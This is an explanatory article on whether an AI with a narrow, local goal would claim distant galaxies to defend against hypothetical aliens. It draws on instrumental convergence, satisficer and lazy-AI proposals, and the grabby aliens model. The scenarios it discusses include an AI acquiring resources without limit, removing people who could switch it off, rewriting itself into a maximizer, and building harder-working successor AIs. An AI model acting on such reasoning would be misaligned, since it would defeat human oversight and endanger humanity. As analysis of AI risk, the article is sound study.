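# Defensive expansion into space by AI against possible alien civilizations

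## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Defensive expansion means occupying distant territory to protect something close to home. Some writers argue that a very capable AI would do this even if its ambitions were small. An AI that cared only about keeping one building in a certain condition would, they think, still claim other stars, though it seems to have no direct use for them. An alien civilization might one day arrive and wreck the building, and an AI that held many star systems could defend it better.

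If the defensive argument works, even an AI with a local goal, meaning one that can be satisfied within a limited region, has a reason to take nearly everything. Many accounts of AI catastrophe feature a machine with an unlimited goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. People often take comfort in the idea of an AI with a local goal, which looks much safer because it could take what it needed and leave the rest to humanity.

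### How writers have put it

An early version of the argument concerned civilizations in general. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) worked out how a civilization could colonize other galaxies. In remarks published by SciTechDaily, Stuart Armstrong called pre-emption "perhaps the best reason for expansion", since a central civilization that wants to stop a breakaway group from spreading does best to get there first. Anders Sandberg applied the idea to aliens who want to turn the universe into parking lots. He said other species might want to prevent that even if they had no interest in owning the universe themselves.

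Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, present expansion into space as self-defence. In a passage that Naudé (2023) quotes in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that even a peaceful species with no intrinsic desire to leave its home solar system should recognize that evolution could produce an imperialistic or xenocidal race on some distant planet, and so "colonizing one's neighborhood, therefore, might be a prudent means of self-defense". They add that at least a few aliens would probably have objectives that led them to interfere with other species, whether to help them, to hurt them or to spread a religion, so the danger doesn't depend on malice.

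Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to AI in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "probably not", partly because if there is even "one thing the AI wishes to defend until the end of time", it will prefer to spend the universe's resources on gathering matter and building defences, in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now. For example, an AI with the simple goal of keeping one particular car red could still build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

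This claim is much bolder than Miller and Felton's about the peaceful species, which was that colonizing a neighbourhood might be prudent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a single thing worth defending is enough to make an AI want the whole universe's resources. They give the alien threat one sentence and don't estimate its probability. They also list two other reasons for wanting those resources that don't involve aliens. An AI may have one preference that nothing fully satisfies, or a goal that it is never certain it has achieved.

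An older statement of the argument is more qualified. *Convergent instrumental strategies*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, lists spreading to all reachable galaxies as fast as possible "in order to forestall the emergence of competing intelligences". According to the page, this might not become a priority if the absence of visible aliens turns out to mean that there is no competition. The page also limits the argument for an AI with a local goal, since threats matter to it only in galaxies from which a return trip is possible.

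### Why resources serve most goals

An agent pursues a final goal (often called "terminal" in writing on AI) for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares the two to a journey in which drivers have many destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. In this literature, saying that an AI "wants" something mostly means that it chooses whichever actions it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings about it.

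Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, including survival and the acquisition of resources. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Omohundro reasoned that all computation and action use space, time, matter and free energy, so "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Bostrom's example, which the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* discusses, is an AI whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

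An AI that calculates pi has an obvious reason to want more computers. It is less obvious why an AI that guards something would keep wanting more resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the most useful example, an AI that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible. It would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. For any plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999, another plan reaches 0.9999 by using the mass and energy of one more star. As long as a slightly better plan always exists and the AI doesn't mind using the extra energy, it never has a reason to stop acquiring resources.

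The same page includes a warning that showing a strategy helps with a goal doesn't show that an agent will adopt it. For someone who wants to get to San Francisco, a $20,000 plane ticket is more useful than staying at home, but a $400 ticket gets them there as well. Likewise, an AI would expand only if expansion were better than every other way of protecting the button.

### The argument in five premises

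None of the authors sets out the reasoning step by step. Spelled out, it needs something like this:

1. **Something to protect.** The AI has a local goal that later events could undo, and it cares about the outcome over a very long time.
2. **A threat.** There is some chance that an alien civilization will arrive within that time and destroy or alter what the AI is protecting.
3. **Safety in territory.** Holding more resources, and holding them earlier, makes the AI more likely to fend that civilization off.
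4. **Cheap expansion.** The footprint cost is small. This is whatever the AI loses, by its own goals, through expanding: effort, added risk, or a built-in preference for limited impact.
5. **No cheaper protection.** Hiding, deterring, bargaining or fortifying a small region would not do the job as well for less.

The conclusion is that the AI will engage in defensive expansion, although it wants none of the territory for itself.

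A rough inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *V* be the value the AI places on keeping its local goal satisfied, *p* the probability that hostile aliens ever come, and *c* the footprint cost, in the same units as *V*. Let *r* be the reduction in the chance of losing, if the aliens do come, that territory gives beyond what the best cheaper defence would give. An AI that maximizes expected value expands when

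*p* × *r* × *V* > *c*.

With invented numbers, if *p* is one in a thousand and *r* is one in a hundred, expansion is worthwhile as long as the AI gives up less than a hundred-thousandth of what it is protecting. A tiny chance of aliens is therefore enough to justify expansion if the AI gives up almost nothing by expanding. The argument fails if the threat is improbable and expansion requires a modest sacrifice, or if an alternative that requires little sacrifice brings *r* close to zero. The inequality also leaves out time, so a loss a billion years from now counts as much as a loss tomorrow, which is a substantial assumption about what the AI values.

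### The empty sky

The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, challenges the threat premise. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and Michael Hart made the question precise in 1975. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) retells Hart's point that a civilization whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could send them throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, with two million as Hart's upper limit. Both figures are tiny compared with the galaxy's age of around ten billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg extended the puzzle to other galaxies. They calculated that more than two and a half million galaxies are close enough that probes launched from them two billion years ago, at half the speed of light, would have reached us by now.

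The strength of the argument depends partly on why we see no sign of alien civilizations, and there are many proposed explanations. If intelligent life is extremely rare, an AI may have nobody to defend against. The threat remains if "grabby" civilizations are expanding fast but are still too far away to see, or if, as the dark forest hypothesis holds, civilizations hide and destroy any others they find.

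The threat premise also relies on instrumental convergence, this time applied to the aliens. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) explicitly treats self-preservation and acquiring resources as goals that any rational alien civilization would share, and infers that it would want to remove threats to its existence. If this reasoning is sound, instrumental convergence explains both why the AI would expand and why aliens would be a danger to it.

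### Probes that copy themselves

The premise that expansion takes few resources rests mainly on the self-replicating probe, which nobody has built. Such a probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, would land on an asteroid or planet, use local material to copy itself, and send the copies onward. The home system would have to supply only the first generation.

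Armstrong and Sandberg tried to estimate that bill. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that occurs in nature, and to automate any task that anyone can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, so they take 30 grams as a reasonable mass for a replicator, including its AI. (A conservative design from 1980 weighed 500 tons.) Power would come from a swarm of solar collectors made out of the planet Mercury. Since each batch of collectors provides energy to mine the next, the whole planet would be gone in about 31 years. Fixed launchers would then fire probes directly at every galaxy in range, with two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest to allow for collisions with dust. Here are their results, with distances converted to light-years:

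| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach, billion light-years | Galaxies in range | Collector output needed, 30-gram replicators | Collector output needed, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last two columns show how much the estimate depends on the replicator's size, though even 11,400 years is short on a cosmic scale. The estimate covers only the launch. It leaves out building fortifications at the destination, keeping billions of separated outposts pursuing the original goal, and any reluctance the AI has about making a large mark on the world. For an AI that places no value on the stars themselves, these could easily make up most of the downside of expanding.

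### How far a claim could reach

No probe can outrun light, and space is expanding, so some galaxies are already out of reach for good. The reachable universe is the region that a probe launched now could ever get to. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and gives its radius, for travel at the speed of light, as 16.5 billion light-years. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so the reachable part holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. Both distances are measured as they are today, with later expansion factored out. About three galaxies leave the reachable universe each year. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of very distant galaxies, are already out of reach.

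For an AI that is guarding something at home, the useful region is much smaller. Suppose it sends a light-speed probe to a galaxy 10 billion light-years away. Anything leaving home today can cover at most 16.5 billion light-years, and the probe has used up 10 billion of them by the time it arrives. Anything that leaves that galaxy afterwards can cover only the remaining 6.5 billion, so it can never reach the AI's home. Attackers who left earlier might still reach it, but an outpost in that galaxy would be set up too late to stop them.

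The cut-off is half the radius of the reachable universe, about 8.25 billion light-years. Ord identifies this as the farthest that anyone could travel and still return, and it is also the limit for bringing back matter or even a message. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) adds that the faster a civilization expands, the larger the share of its final territory from which no signal can ever reach home. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so on this reasoning a purely local goal gives no defensive reason to claim the other seven-eighths of the reachable universe. This somewhat weakens appeals to "the universe's resources", although by Armstrong and Sandberg's count more than 760 million galaxies remain within the cut-off.

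These distances are based on the assumption that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. Ord points out that this is the most widely accepted model but is not settled, and that the limits might not hold if the acceleration stopped.

### Claiming territory and striking first

Writers use "pre-emption" to mean either a pre-emptive claim, which is occupying empty territory before a rival can reach it, or a pre-emptive strike, which is attacking another civilization before it can attack. Naudé cites work on both within a few pages. On claims, he cites a 2018 paper by Sandberg for the idea that the civilization with the most resources "completely pre-empts the other" in a race to colonize. He also cites a 2011 warning by Seth Baum and colleagues about a "preemptive strike" on humanity.

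Miller and Felton's passage and Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence both concern claiming territory before anyone else arrives, which an AI could do without ever detecting an alien. A strike, by contrast, needs a target whose location the attacker knows, and it may reveal the attacker's position. An argument that striking first is rational therefore does little to support defensive expansion, and someone who thinks interstellar war is absurd could still accept the case for claiming empty galaxies.

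The word "empty" also describes only the destination. The first probes would leave from Earth or somewhere near it, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's most straightforward way to get even a few solar systems' worth of resources starts with extracting Earth's, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Most of the danger to humanity from an AI claiming distant galaxies would come at the start of the expansion.

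One act can still lead to the other. Baum and colleagues warned that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expansive civilization, because aliens who saw it that way might attack to keep it from growing into a threat. The same would apply to an AI from Earth. If others are watching, claiming territory could provoke the attack that the territory was meant to prevent, and the premise that territory makes an AI safer has to account for that risk.

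## How a local goal can lead an AI to want distant resources

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose only goal is to keep one particular car red. It would start by storing paint, building a garage and securing a power supply. After that it might deal with people who could switch it off, and then with asteroids. Each danger is rarer or further off than the one before, and takes more matter to guard against. The ageing of the Sun might eventually make the AI move to one other star, but the danger of hostile aliens could make it want millions of stars.

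The inequality *p* × *r* × *V* > *c* treats expansion as a yes-or-no choice. To see how far an AI would go, let *R* be the matter and energy it holds, *P*(*R*) the chance that the car stays red when it holds that much, *V* the value it places on the car staying red, and *C*(*R*) the footprint cost of getting and keeping *R*. An AI that maximizes expected value picks the *R* that makes

*P*(*R*) × *V* − *C*(*R*)

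as large as possible. It therefore goes on expanding while

*P*′(*R*) × *V* > *C*′(*R*),

where *P*′ and *C*′ are the changes in *P* and *C* from one more unit of resources. If there is no footprint cost, the right-hand side is zero, and any improvement in the car's chances is enough, however small. The AI stops only when extra resources no longer help at all or when none are left within reach. (Assume for now that more territory does make the car safer. The formula, like the inequality, leaves out time.)

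In an online discussion of why nobody sees alien AIs, one participant objected that energy from other stars is mostly irrelevant to a local goal, because space travel is slow and a powerful AI would work fast. The participant couldn't think of a likely goal for one star system that would justify spending hundreds of millennia on taking over a galaxy. Another replied that some goals are confined to one place but have no upper limit, such as concentrating as much as possible of some substance there. The reply added that even an easy goal can absorb endless resources in the pursuit of certainty, as with Arbital's button. Defensive expansion is an example of this pursuit of certainty. The AI can keep the car red without other stars, but it claims them to remove a little of the remaining doubt. The slowness of space travel matters much less for a job that never ends than for one that ends next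 week.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance that hostile aliens ever arrive and destroy the car is 1 in 1,000, and that territory can cut this chance by a tenth at most. Leaving other dangers aside, *P* rises from 0.9990 to 0.9991, so all the territory in the universe is worth one ten-thousandth of *V*. The AI stays at home if it would lose more than that by expanding, whether through effort or through risk. For example, if there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that people notice the preparations, switch the AI off and repaint the car, that risk is twice as large as the benefit.

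A cost that grows with each new star system works differently, because it limits how far the AI goes. Suppose the first thousand systems provide half of the possible benefit and later ones provide less and less, so that *P*(*R*) = 0.999 + 0.0001 × *R*/(*R* + 1,000), with *R* now counted in star systems. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives these results:

| Footprint cost per star system, as a share of *V* | Star systems the AI claims |
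|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million, or more | none |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 999,000 |
| zero | all it can reach |

The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so even the AI in the third row would leave almost all of the galaxy alone. An AI with a local goal takes everything only if claiming each additional system has no downside, or a downside that keeps shrinking as fast as the benefit does. Self-replicating probes make this more plausible, because they would keep the resources needed for each launch low. But other downsides would keep growing, since every additional outpost is another place where copies of the AI might drift from the original goal and become a threat.

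### When resources are free

The zero-cost case has the best formal support. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. At every step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources assigned to a region determine what the AI can do there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The AI follows the plan that maximizes the total value it places on the final states of all the regions.

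The argument is about regions to which the AI is indifferent, meaning that it has no preference about what happens there. For the AI with the car, that is everywhere except the garage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan in such a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and also produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels.

They prove that if the AI can carry out a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one equally good plan includes it. An optimal AI may therefore take the resources but doesn't have to. If the new resources also make possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the AI could do without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This stronger result still holds if the AI cares somewhat about the region itself, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.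 This maximum loss, written Δ*u*, plays the same role as the footprint cost.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region the AI doesn't value.

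The toy AI always has a use for the energy because it always has another 0 to flip. If every valued digit in the same universe started at 1, an AI that burned the worthless region would do no better than one that left it alone. Likewise, a red car in a sound garage is already in the best possible state, so the condition for the stronger theorem fails and only the weaker one applies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly proves that adding options without giving anything up can never lower the best result an agent can achieve, but the proof allows for that result to stay the same.

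In the defensive argument, the alien threat fills this gap, because the AI could lose the car to aliens and only outside resources could prevent that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can't easily represent such a threat. Its regions affect one another only through the AI's pool of resources, so an alien fleet can't cross from one region into the next. The theorems support the claim that an AI would take distant resources that are free and useful, but they don't establish whether distant territory is free or useful for defence.

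### Agents that might stop

Limiting how much an AI can value anything is an obvious way to restrain it, but the AI might still seek distant resources. In another online exchange, a participant who had just wanted a sandwich argued that no plan that harnessed the Sun would be more efficient than walking to a sandwich shop, so an AI with the same goal wouldn't use the stars. Another participant replied that the AI would still want to be sure that the sandwich was genuine, that nobody could steal it, and that it could make a replacement if anything went wrong. Taking over the universe would add only a tiny amount of expected utility, but that would be reason enough if the AI lost nothing by doing so.

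The reply is correct about an AI that maximizes a bounded utility function. The AI in the worked example already had a ceiling on *V*, and it expands anyway because *P* is below 1. The first participant is also partly right, because the reply assumes that a larger footprint has no downside. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a satisfied preference to a person's desire for oxygen, which matters enormously to a diver with a broken air supply and hardly at all on the surface. People on the surface don't hoard oxygen canisters, even though there is some chance they will need one, partly because canisters cost money and take up space.

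In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that an agent could accept any plan that is good enough, without looking for the best one. Such an agent is called a satisficer. In the worked example, the car has a 0.9990 chance of surviving if the AI stays at home, so a satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 has no reason to leave. With a threshold of 0.99905, it would claim a thousand star systems and stop. The danger from a satisficer therefore depends on whether local defences can meet its threshold.

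In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) doubts that satisficers are safe. He notes that a maximizer always takes the best decision available, so in expectation it never does worse than a satisficer with the same goal. If a satisficer knows a plan that would meet its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and having the maximizer carry out the plan. When the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is easier.

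Readers of the post pointed out that the argument makes becoming a maximizer only one acceptable option among several, and that a satisficer already above its threshold doesn't need it. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the threshold. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and could expect exactly nine, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter noted that she wouldn't need to do this if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, and Armstrong accepted that such a satisficer would often act like a maximizer anyway.

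Sally's habit of settling leaves her below her target. An AI whose garage already meets its threshold is not in that situation, so her example gives it no reason to change. A more serious worry is that a satisficer, by definition, could choose any plan that is good enough. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a lazy AI might find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI and give it the job. This is more likely when the job is to guard something forever than when it is a one-off task, because the AI needs something to carry on the work. If the new AI is a maximizer, it might expand across the stars to protect a car that the first AI considered safe enough.

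Where the limit is placed also matters. One commenter on Armstrong's post distinguished an AI that is content once its *expected* number of paperclips reaches nine from an AI that counts no paperclips beyond the ninth. The first would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. The second would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips, which seems more sensible. Capping the count doesn't help in the car example, however. The car is either red or it isn't, so there is no surplus to ignore, and the AI maximizes *P*(*R*) and keeps expanding. With a threshold on the expectation, the AI would stop once *P*(*R*) reached that threshold.

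Goals with deadlines are simpler. When the person with the sandwich added that it had to come quickly, the other participant agreed that this seemed safer. If the AI has to keep the car red for ten years, a fleet arriving in a million years can't affect its success, and probes launched now couldn't get much further than the nearest stars before the deadline. *P*′(*R*) is then practically zero for distant matter. The remaining risk, according to the other participant, is that an AI that misses its deadline keeps running and takes over the universe to find out whether it could travel back in time and succeed. This scenario is strange, but designers could guard against more ordinary versions of it by making the AI shut down at the deadline. A proposal called *Lazy AI* similarly gives the system its full reward only if it stops acting once it has done enough.

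Designers could also build in an aversion to large effects. One suggestion in *Laziness in AI* is to have an AI minimize the computation it uses for planning, which designers could measure in joules. Any such penalty is part of *C*(*R*) in the formula, and it doesn't have to be large to prevent defensive expansion. A paperclip maximizer can roughly double its output by acquiring a second galaxy like its first, so only an enormous penalty would stop it. But the AI with the car gains at most 10⁻⁴ of *V* from all the galaxies together, so an aversion to leaving the solar system equal to a thousandth of *V* would be at least ten times as large as the gain.

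The penalty has to cover everything the AI causes. An AI penalized only for its own energy use could build another system without being penalized for the energy that system uses.

### Goals in combination

A real AI might have many goals, and writers disagree about whether that makes expansion more or less likely. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that messier and more complicated goals make an AI more likely to want unlimited resources, because a single preference that nothing fully satisfies is enough to make it want the universe's resources.

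The philosopher David Thorstad draws nearly the opposite conclusion about agents with many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Additional goals can give an AI more reason to take distant resources, but also more reason to leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider goals that the galaxies would help achieve, while Thorstad has in mind goals that taking them would work against. Neither position follows from the number of goals alone, because the AI's choice depends on whether any of its goals give it a reason to hold back, and how strong that reason is compared with a very small gain in safety.

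A similar problem arises in work on present-day AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should give AIs the harmless things they want, such as a high score on a task, as long as developers don't catch the AIs undermining human control. An AI that already has 99% of what it wants gains little from a takeover. But if an AI's preferences are, by weight, 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones driving most of its behavior. The easy ones still restrain the AI, because it would lose much of what it wants if developers caught it misbehaving.

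Redwood Research counts preferences about what happens far away or in the future as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over those things. By that standard, the desire for a car to stay red forever is hard to satisfy, even though the car is cheap. Developers can give the AI the car and the garage, but they can't guarantee that aliens from another galaxy will never interfere with it.

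An AI with one unlimited goal might want the galaxies to pursue that goal. Its expansion would then be ordinary resource acquisition, and would happen even if there were no aliens.

### What instrumental convergence leaves open

Philosophers have recently questioned how much anyone can predict about an AI from the usefulness of resources alone. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that makes a series of choices leading to one of a finite set of outcomes. He gives the agent a utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and counts a goal as convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He also proves that no measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face without some information about its final goals.

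His result becomes more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an AI that can send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies would likely be such an agent. This helps the defensive argument. But a random utility function represents complete ignorance about what the agent wants. If we know that an AI has a local goal and an aversion to large effects, the actions that most random goals would recommend are a poor guide to what it will do.

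Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often merge. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The sandwich argument alone establishes only Goal Realization. To get from there to Goal Pursuit, the footprint cost must be low and there must be no better alternative. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires those conditions to hold on Earth as well as in empty space.

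Thorstad also criticizes a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorems show that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so the same theorems now imply that the agent does better by entering it for most ways of assigning rewards. He concludes that the number of available states is little guide to how a sensible agent would behave. Likewise, a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

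This part of the criticism does little to weaken the defensive argument, which is about what would protect a particular goal and doesn't depend on counting goals or options. Thorstad's bank robbery example is a bigger problem because it concerns the footprint cost directly. He has less support for the claim that capable AIs would have such scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real opportunities.

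### Building in frugal goals

If a modest penalty on an AI's footprint is enough to prevent defensive expansion, developers might build one in. A critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested that developers could plausibly give an AI goals it can satisfy within the solar system, or a preference for using few resources. A participant in the discussion of alien AIs thought that early prototypes would probably have goals limited to one planet, to make them easier to reason about and to contain any damage. Even the designers of a weapon would have little reason to make it care about other stars. On this view, the sky could look empty partly because most AIs never leave their home systems.

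In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that companies won't build lazy AIs because such AIs are less profitable, and that nobody knows how to instil any goal reliably with current methods. They think that even a huge international effort to make an AI lazy would produce "something like a surface patch". The AI could say that it disliked working too hard, and mostly act that way, then lose the trait as it became more capable and modified itself. Their main reason is that a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes a little, but not too much, and never builds anything that pushes harder.

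The objection about profit doesn't apply very well to this case, because customers want an AI to work hard on tasks that nearly always have local results and an end date. The objection about training is harder to answer, although it rests on predictions that Yudkowsky and Soares make about systems nobody has built. Their argument doesn't require the AI to lose its frugality completely. It would be enough for the AI to learn to be frugal in its own actions but not in those of the systems it builds, because the first generation of probes could then carry out the expansion.

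## The grabby aliens model and when expanding civilizations would meet

Defensive expansion only makes sense if another civilization is expanding too, and the case for starting now depends on how soon the two civilizations would meet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) put the meeting roughly 200 million to 2 billion years from now in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Their model has only three free parameters, which they estimate from Earth's history, today's date and the fact that we see no aliens.

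The model covers grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Their motives make little difference to the model. The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors point out that when new territory offers resources, behaviour that leads to colonizing it tends to spread. An AI that claimed galaxies only to keep a car red would also count as grabby, as long as it changed them visibly and kept new civilizations from arising in them.

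### Hard steps

The model starts from a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because Carter thought biology and the physics of stars were unrelated. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets it would therefore never evolve, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late in the star's life.

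Carter explained the delay with "hard steps", evolutionary changes that are essential for intelligent life but unlikely to happen in the time available. The origin of the genetic code was one of his candidates. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, which must happen in order, and that step *i* would take *a*ᵢ years on average, where each *a*ᵢ is much longer than the available time *T*. The chance of completing all of them is then approximately

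*P* ≈ *T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ).

For example, if each step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion, the chance of completing one step is about 5%, and the chance of completing two is about 0.1%. Harder steps make the chance smaller, but how fast it grows with time depends only on the number of steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life.

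Researchers introduced this mathematics in 1953 to describe cancer. A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the power law matches the ages at which people develop the disease.

The formula can also be used to estimate *n*. Among the rare planets that complete every step in time, each hard step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's habitable window as 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. The remaining time implies 3.9 steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing imply 12.5. They settle on six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

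### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of two thousand. If the chance of advanced life grows as a high power of time, most of it should appear on planets around these long-lived stars, far in the future. To find out how early we are, Hanson and colleagues calculate how often advanced life appears at each date *t*:

*α*(*t*) ∝ ∫ (*t* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *ρ*(*b*) × [*H*(*L*) − *H*(*t* − *b*)] d*b*.

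Here *b* is a star's formation date and *ρ*(*b*) is the rate at which suitable stars were forming at that date. The first factor is the hard-steps law for a planet of age *t* − *b*. The bracket is the share of planets that last longer than that age but no longer than *L*, the longest lifetime the calculation allows for a habitable planet.

Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, which removes nearly all of the advantage of small stars, we are still among the first 11% of advanced life to appear, assuming six hard steps. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are within the first 1% for nearly every combination of assumptions that Hanson and colleagues tried.

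In the grabby aliens model, expanding civilizations set a deadline for others to arise. If they will soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise independently after that, because even the planets around long-lived stars will already be taken. Every civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore arise early.

### Three parameters

In the simulations, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given galaxy-sized volume by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, unless another civilization has taken the volume first. Every civilization then expands at the same speed *s* until it meets another. Only three numbers need estimating:

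- **The power *n*** comes from the count of hard steps. It can be higher than the number for a single planet, because a galaxy contains stars of many ages. Easy but slow steps lower it, and hard steps still ahead of us would raise it.
- **The time constant *k*** comes from today's date. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a possible origin of a grabby civilization, and assume that our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of origin dates.
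- **The speed *s*** comes from the empty sky. If other civilizations held much of the universe and expanded slowly, we should see them.

Hanson and colleagues use an analogy to defend treating humans as an example of an expanding civilization, even though we might never become one. Someone on an unfamiliar planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth, can infer how strong gravity is, whether or not they actually jump.

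### From random origins to a contact date

The simulation is simple enough to describe in full:

1. Scatter up to 100 million candidate origins at random positions in a box, with random dates that follow the power law.
2. Go through them from earliest to latest, and delete any candidate whose position an earlier civilization has already reached.
3. For each survivor, find the civilization whose frontier would be the first to arrive at its home. If both expand, they meet halfway between the survivor's origin date and that arrival date.
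4. Give Earth a random rank among the survivors, and set the clock so that the civilization with this rank starts today.

Because space is expanding, the simulation uses coordinates that stretch with the universe and converts the results into ordinary years at the end.

These are the results for two scenarios. In each cell, a quarter of civilizations fall below the first figure and a quarter above the second.

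| | *n* = 6, half the speed of light | *n* = 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Origin date, billion years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time from origin until the first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Share of the universe still empty at the origin date | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

The headline range of 200 million to 2 billion years runs from the lower quartile of the faster scenario to about the upper quartile of the slower one. In 1% of cases, the first meeting comes within 19 million years in the slower scenario and 6 million in the faster one.

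Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. This works out at roughly one origin per million galaxies. By their count of galaxies, neighbouring civilizations would start about 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. These distances are well within the 8.25 billion light-years from which a probe launched today could still return. If the model is right, a defender guarding something at home could therefore have neighbours in the region where outposts might help.

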